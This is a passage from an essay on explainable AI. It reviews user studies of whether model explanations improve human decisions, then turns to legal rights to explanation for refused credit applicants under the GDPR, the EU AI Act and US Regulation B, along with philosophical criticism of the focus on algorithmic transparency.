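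Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions without explanations. Turek reports that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful, and that the effort of interpreting explanations could make users do worse. He also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings.

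In one study, a system built by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained its diagnoses of collapsed lung to radiologists by showing them similar X-rays from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition. They had learned something about the system, but this doesn't show that they diagnosed patients any better.

The benefit for engineers is clearer. Someone can poison an image classifier so that it gives wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger, such as a patch of colour, appears in the picture. According to Turek, a person using an explanation tool from Carnegie Mellon University was better at detecting poisoned classifiers than the automated systems available in September 2020. The person could test a suspected trigger by adding it to other images.

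*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a team's failed attempt to explain a neural network they had trained to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The network played well and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", but their software produced nothing sensible. After much debugging, they suspected that the problem was the network itself. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so it had no strategy for the software to explain.

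This was a failure for both the relevance assumption and the team, but it was a useful discovery because the high score had hidden the weakness.

Their first experiment with people also had limited success. Participants spent about an hour with explanations of an AI that played StarCraft II, a strategy game. The AI needed so many tactics to play well that no explanation could cover them for a layperson in that time. The reduction assumption failed here because of the time limit, regardless of what an expert with more time might have learned.

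### Predicting a model and using it well

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked whether people benefit from seeing how a simple model works. Their participants, all from Mechanical Turk, estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone given a model saw the same apartments and the same model estimates. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw a black box. The model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, for some participants and eight features for others.

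The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. For each apartment, the others guessed the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own. People who could see the two-feature model were much better at guessing its estimates. The test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations from the other groups.

The participants didn't use the model any better, however. Although they reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments than people who had the eight-feature black box. They would have done better to copy the model, because it was more accurate than they were.

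The final apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed *closer* to the bad estimate than people who couldn't. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again (about 0.3) when 750 new participants did the task with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

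Further experiments suggest that this happened because the weights distracted people from the apartment's unusual number of bathrooms. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Since a small change to the screen removed the harm, we shouldn't conclude that transparency always makes mistakes harder to spot, although the change added information about the apartment rather than an explanation of the model.

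The more durable result is that people can learn to predict a model without learning when to follow it. Even prediction is harder to measure than it seems. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, who studied 69 participants, warn that the traditional ways of scoring it can produce misleading results. For instance, counting only correct guesses gives the same score to someone who names a game-playing AI's second choice of move and someone who names its worst.

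### Accuracy when people and AI are equally good

Several studies had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies the AI was much better than the people, and usually better than the two together. Three examples from their review stand here beside their own result for beer reviews:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
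|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Guessing a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues, AI shows its confidence) | 82% | 84% | 89% |

When an AI is more accurate than the person using it, an explanation can raise the person's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often. Suppose a loan officer judges 60 per cent of applicants correctly and the model judges 80 per cent correctly. If she follows the model on a random half of the cases, she will be right about 70 per cent of the time. If an explanation persuades her to follow it on a random 90 per cent, she will be right about 78 per cent of the time, even though she is no better at telling its good estimates from its bad ones. Letting the model decide every case would raise the figure to 80 per cent.

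Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two of them, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. They learned after each review whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent. Copying the AI would not earn the bonus, because it was right only 84 per cent of the time. In the third task, participants answered 20 questions from the law-school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. Depending on the condition, they had no AI, saw its answer and its confidence, or saw an explanation as well. In the review tasks, the explanation consisted of highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a researcher.

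When people saw the AI's confidence score without an explanation, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks. Adding explanations brought no measurable further gain. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent with confidence alone and 88 per cent when LIME also highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. Given how much the scores varied, explanations are unlikely to have a true benefit of more than about one percentage point, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result.

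The average combines two opposite effects. Highlighting the reasons for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and the law-school questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. The AI was wrong about only eight reviews in each set, so the figures for people's accuracy when it was wrong depend on very few texts.

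This seems to contradict Turek, who reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Both could be right if explanations expose the mistakes people can recognise but make other mistakes more convincing. That would fit the book review results, but neither source tests it directly.

On the law-school questions, 63 per cent of participants who saw explanations written by a researcher found the AI's assistance helpful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The two groups were equally accurate, so a satisfaction survey would be a misleading test of whether the explanations improved people's answers.

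These experiments are old for this field, and they used AI systems much weaker than today's. But the worry about persuasion has lasted, and the experiment with language models that Afroogh and colleagues cite supports it.

### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better on average than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

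Most of those AI systems were not generative. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new papers, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for generative AI, from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison, because most did not test the AI alone.

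They also found that people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the best evidence for the benefit assumption in the recent literature, and there is a lot of it, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in task, participants or system. The researchers tested several such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these comparisons exploratory. They link explanations only to gains over people working alone, whereas they link dividing the work between people and AI to gains over the better of the two as well. A persuasive explanation from a better system could produce a gain over people working alone, as it did for the loan officer.

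Automating the review also makes its findings somewhat less certain. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and a second AI agent from another company agreed with 83 per cent of a sample of decisions about which papers to include. The disagreements were over papers whose full text the second agent couldn't get.

Another reason explanations might do more good now is that a language model's explanation can contain facts and arguments that are new to the reader, whereas a highlighted word in a beer review only repeats what she can read for herself. If she checks the argument and finds it sound, she has a reason to accept the answer, even if the model reached it in some other way. She would benefit from learning about the subject, but this wouldn't show that she had gained the understanding of the model that XAI researchers promised.

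### When explanations have helped

Defenders of XAI can reply that the poor results come from badly chosen tasks, unsuitable users or confusing screens, and some of the evidence supports them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments by asking how much an explanation could add to what people already knew. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether texts were positive or negative, and hardly improved. The explanations in the second experiment contained little useful information that people lacked, so even a perfect reader could have gained almost nothing from them. Similarly, a loan officer who already treats low income as a risk gains little when she reads that low income raised an applicant's risk score.

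The best example of explanations that worked comes from Druce and colleagues, who simplified their StarCraft task after the first attempt. Participants defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group over to an AI. The researchers used hidden rules to make the AI fail in about a third of the rounds. One rule made it stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then again after studying explanations of its past moves.

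Druce and colleagues found that participants understood the AI better and scored higher after receiving explanations. Participants handed over control when the AI was likely to do well and kept it when it wasn't. Some also moved their own marines to lure enemies out of the corner where the AI would fail. Practice could account for part of the improvement, but the study found no significant improvement without explanations.

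Participants had played 50 to 100 hours of StarCraft and arrived with firm ideas about how a game's AI behaves. After the AI failed a few times, some called it terrible and didn't want to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way, and some said that the AI was scared of big enemies. The researchers had to do a lot of teaching, which included walking participants through the screen, having them read explanations aloud, and showing them contrasting examples of good and bad play.

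So explanations can improve decisions when the user has a real choice about when to rely on the AI, can learn the pattern in its weaknesses, and receives training. The pattern was easy to find here because the researchers had built it in, but a bank's network may fail in ways that no short rule describes. Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that people can't predict, which fits Rudin's views.

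If researchers call a task unsuitable only after an explanation has failed on it, no result could ever count against XAI. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes having people do the task without explanations first, then choosing the explanations that would add most to what they know. If these fail too, researchers can't blame the task. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) recommends testing explanations for a particular use, comparing them with aids that aren't explanations, and finally testing them with the people who would use them. The comparison matters because the confidence score and the note about the unusual apartment both helped people and are simpler than an explanation of the model.

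### From crowd workers to professionals

About 85 per cent of DARPA's participants were unsupervised, and both Bansal and colleagues and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk. Their participants had little at stake. In Bansal and colleagues' study, judging a review took about 17 seconds, and a session paid $3.35 on average. Only 35 per cent of those who signed up for the study's law-school questions passed the screening and finished.

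Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found that crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Like the result on explanations, this compares experiments that differed in other ways, but it's a reason not to assume that a figure measured on Mechanical Turk applies in a hospital.

A radiologist knows far more about X-rays than a crowd worker does, which may help her notice when an explanation makes no medical sense. She may also use the same system for years and learn how it tends to behave. But in a study that Afroogh and colleagues cite, biased advice misled clinicians even when it came with explanations.

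Professionals can be in a worse position to learn than crowd workers. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each review whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines ten studies that gave feedback on performance during the main task, nearly all involving classification or prediction. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. She therefore has much less chance than those participants of discovering that a convincing explanation came with a bad estimate.

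Experiments with crowd workers are good evidence against the idea that explanations help automatically, because one fair test in which explanations don't help is enough to refute it. The experiments also show how attention works on a crowded screen, which probably varies less between people than medical knowledge does. But a hospital can't use them to estimate how much its radiologists would gain from explanations.

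Most refused applicants are laypeople, like the crowd workers in these experiments. Crowd workers are therefore reasonable stand-ins for applicants in their knowledge of machine learning, but not in their motives, because an applicant cares about the result and may spend days on it. The tasks differ even more. People who price apartments or judge beer reviews use a model's advice to make their own decision, whereas an applicant has received someone else's decision and wants to know whether she can challenge it.

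## Legal duties to explain and criticism of the focus on algorithms

Lawmakers have had to decide what a refused applicant is entitled to know. When someone uses their rules to challenge a real decision, we can see which missing facts made the challenge harder. The rules alone don't prove what people need, since lobbying and habit also shape laws.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or the person's agreement, they can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

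Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase gives her a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions one only in its preamble. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law article, still called the right's existence contested and interpreted the GDPR as granting mainly rights to information.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But that score indicated very good credit standing, so it couldn't explain the refusal.

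The agency had not refused her itself, but the rule still applied to it. The Court had decided in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told CK enough, although it had added nothing since. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what she would need. The expert listed:

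- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The agency can't plead that its calculations are too complicated to explain. It has to let her understand which of her data it used and explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one it showed her. The Court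 added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court based all this on the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest decisions. A neural network's formula would not help CK contest a decision. But the Court ruled out only complex formulas, so a bank that uses a points table like Chen and colleagues' could probably satisfy the Court with the table and a few sentences of explanation.

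The words "actually applied" create a difficulty for surrogate models. Rudin warned that a surrogate may rely on different features from the model it explains. If it does, it describes principles that the bank did not apply. Counterfactuals are safer because the bank can check them on its own model.

CK is also entitled to more than Zednik thought the law gave people in her position. She has a right to an outline of the procedure and, under a separate part of the same article, to see her data, which would let her spot a mistyped income.

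CK has no equally direct way to check the explanation itself. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to, since a company could otherwise tell her anything. The Court of Justice answered that her right of access lets her check the data. If a company claims that the rest of the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. This resembles the confidential auditor whom Burrell proposed for secret code. The ruling also bars an Austrian law that generally refused access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. But an official may check the explanation instead of CK, and he may be no better than she is at telling a true explanation from a plausible one.

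### The AI Act's right to an explanation

If a loan officer refuses a loan after considering a score along with other evidence, the decision may not be automated enough for the GDPR right to apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover such cases. The European Commission's text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets a person ask whoever used the system to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the decision's main elements.

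The system must be one the Act lists as high-risk, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, takes this to mean that the right matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

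It is unclear who can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover until 2 December 2027.

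Another amended provision may have a longer-lasting effect. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this could mean that a bank never has to give anyone an Article 86 explanation of its present credit model if it leaves the model unchanged, though a court might read the provision more narrowly.

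The duty is also loosely defined. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written by the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must give people what they need to challenge decisions effectively.

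The role of an AI system in a decision depends on how the institution uses it. A loan officer might follow the score automatically, consult it only in doubtful cases or ignore it. SHAP would return the same feature scores in all three cases, because it analyses only the model. To explain the decision to the applicant, the bank also has to know how its staff use the score.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

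American law requires less but has required it for much longer. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to the lender's reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender generally has to notify an applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a passing score.

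According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. If it scored the age of her car, it has to say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, such a factor is nonintuitive, and Regulation B requires the lender to disclose it but not to explain its relevance.

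The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons in a points system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 58 and an applicant has 45 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
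|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Age of accounts | 10 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Debt | 15 | 20 | 5 | 17 | 2 |

The first method ranks income first, and the second ranks the age of her accounts first. Both are feature attributions with a baseline, and lenders were using them long before SHAP existed. The commentary accepts either baseline, so the lender can choose between them. Lundberg and Lee's proof of uniqueness doesn't determine which baseline to use either. For an applicant who wants to know how she missed the pass mark, the people who just passed are the more useful comparison.

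A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs SHAP or something similar. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But those two methods need points for each factor, so they can't produce results for a neural network that could be used for comparison.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, warned lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific, accurate reasons. It added that post hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not from guidance.

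A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets applicants check some of the data behind a decision. If a lender refuses an applicant partly because of a credit agency's report, it has to name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The report wouldn't reveal that a bank clerk had mistyped the applicant's income, because that mistake would be in the bank's records, not the agency's.

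| Rule | What a refused applicant can obtain | Whether XAI methods can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to data | The personal data the company holds about her | No, it comes from the company's records |
| GDPR, logic involved | The procedure and principles applied, and possibly which changes would have altered the result | In part, by running the model on altered data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The elements in part, the role not at all |
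| Regulation B | The principal factors that counted against her | Yes, if the attribution is accurate |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The credit agency's report | No, it comes from the agency's records |

So American and European lawmakers treat input factors as relevant, which supports the relevance assumption. They also treat the accuracy of the data as relevant and, in Article 86, the system's role in the decision, but an explanation of the model gives an applicant neither. None of the five rules clearly entitles the applicant to know why the bank chose this model or thinks it fair to judge people by these factors.

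### The case against looking inside

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, think this last omission is typical of demands for transparency. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) they listed ten limits of using transparency to hold algorithms to account. Disclosure achieves little, for example, if nobody has the power to act on it. It can also make each citizen responsible for finding and interpreting information. An organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it among many unimportant ones. A system may also change after someone has inspected it. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, rules and organisations that work with the software, as well as inside it.

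CK's case illustrates the first two limits. She had a favourable ruling in 2019, but the city declined to enforce it, and in 2025 the courts were still deciding what the agency owed her. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. But the case also shows why someone might want to look inside the system. CK already knew which companies had dealt with her and what they had decided, but she didn't have a true account of how the agency had reached its assessment.

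Kroll argued that people can understand any system through its design and purpose, and that focusing on its inner workings obscures questions of power. The expert's list of CK's data, which includes her sex and address, gives his argument some support. She could object to a company judging her by these details even if she did not know how many points each was worth, and she could not work out from the points whether the practice was acceptable. To judge that, she would need to know who chose the data and why.

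The philosopher Eugenia Stamboliev criticises XAI for depoliticising transparency. In *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (2023), she argues that we should worry less about algorithmic transparency and more about empowering citizens. As a political demand, transparency concerns who may use a system on whom, and who is accountable for it. XAI can turn this demand into a technical problem that experts solve by producing a better explanation. An institution can then offer people feature scores when they wanted a say in whether it should use the system.

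Her criticism fits an employment office that publishes an explanation of its algorithm after deciding to buy it. The more worried people whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed asked about intentions, which a feature score wouldn't explain. Her criticism fits American credit law less well. Congress put the duty to give reasons into a law against discrimination, partly because lenders who must state their reasons find it harder to hide prejudice. A list of factors served a political purpose there because a statute required it and a regulator enforced the requirement. This suggests that explanations depoliticise a decision when an institution offers them instead of a right to challenge it, and not simply because they are technical.

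### Whether public justification requires explainable systems

In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that AI systems need to be explainable because institutions in a democracy owe people reasons they can understand for decisions that affect their important interests. An institution can't give such reasons if it relies on a system nobody can explain.

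Zerilli and his colleagues object that human minds are opaque too. Maclure answers that institutions have long made up for this. A judge can't report what happened in her brain, but she has to write a judgment, and a higher court can reverse it if the reasons are bad. He concludes that we should compare a neural network with a court and its procedures, not with a single brain.

In 2023, Michael Da Silva, writing about medicine, used this reply against Maclure. He argued that if institutions can make up for the opacity of human minds, they can do the same for machines. A health service could explain publicly why it permits a diagnostic system, by citing trials, rules for its use and a complaints procedure, even if it couldn't explain any single diagnosis. Da Silva concludes that the most plausible version of Maclure's argument requires only reasons for permitting the system, and so doesn't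 support a demand for explainable AI.

Da Silva's argument is persuasive for a diagnostic system, because a patient usually wants the right diagnosis and doctors can often check it with another test. It is less persuasive for a refused loan, because good reasons for permitting the bank's model, like the certificates Afroogh and colleagues propose, would not show an applicant whether the model was wrong about her. If she has a right to contest the refusal, then, as Maclure thinks, the bank owes her reasons about her own case. But the facts the Court of Justice considered relevant are her data, an outline of the procedure and perhaps some counterfactuals. A bank can supply much of this even if nobody understands how its network works internally, so Maclure's argument supports a weaker requirement than that the model be interpretable.

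### How organisations use explanations

Defenders of XAI can reply that they never offered technical explanation as a substitute for courts, audits or politics. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, described explanation, statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees as different ways to hold AI systems to account. They wanted the law to require explanations only where the benefits outweigh the costs. On this view, Ananny and Crawford have shown that explanation is insufficient, but few of its defenders had claimed otherwise.

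The reply is fair to most researchers, but explanations also have to reach the people who need them. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Most of the explanation tools these organisations had deployed served engineers debugging the models, not the people the models affected. Technical explanation can therefore be a working part of quality control, but a company can use XAI extensively and still have no explanation to send to someone like CK. The interviews took place before the Court's ruling, which gives companies that sell credit scores in Europe a stronger reason to write explanations for outsiders.

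Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools' results sometimes conflicted with a radiologist's first opinion, and the tools gave no reasons. In only one department did the radiologists regularly use the results in their final judgements, and they did so by developing their own ways of questioning what the tool had found. In the other two, the results seldom changed how radiologists reached a diagnosis. Explanations from the software might have helped those two departments, but the successful one managed without them because its staff made time to investigate disagreements.

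Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues (2022) spent 31 months with the Dutch police, who used a learning algorithm to predict where crimes would happen. Intelligence officers had to pass its predictions on to police managers and explain them. At first they delivered the predictions, and later they interpreted them. Because they couldn't find out why the algorithm had predicted crime in a particular place, they eventually replaced its predictions with their own judgements.

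Both sides of the dispute can use this result. A good explanation of the predictions might have given the officers less reason to replace them. But once the officers had replaced them, a resident who asked why patrols kept coming to her street would have learned little from the algorithm's feature scores, because those scores described a prediction the officers had set aside.
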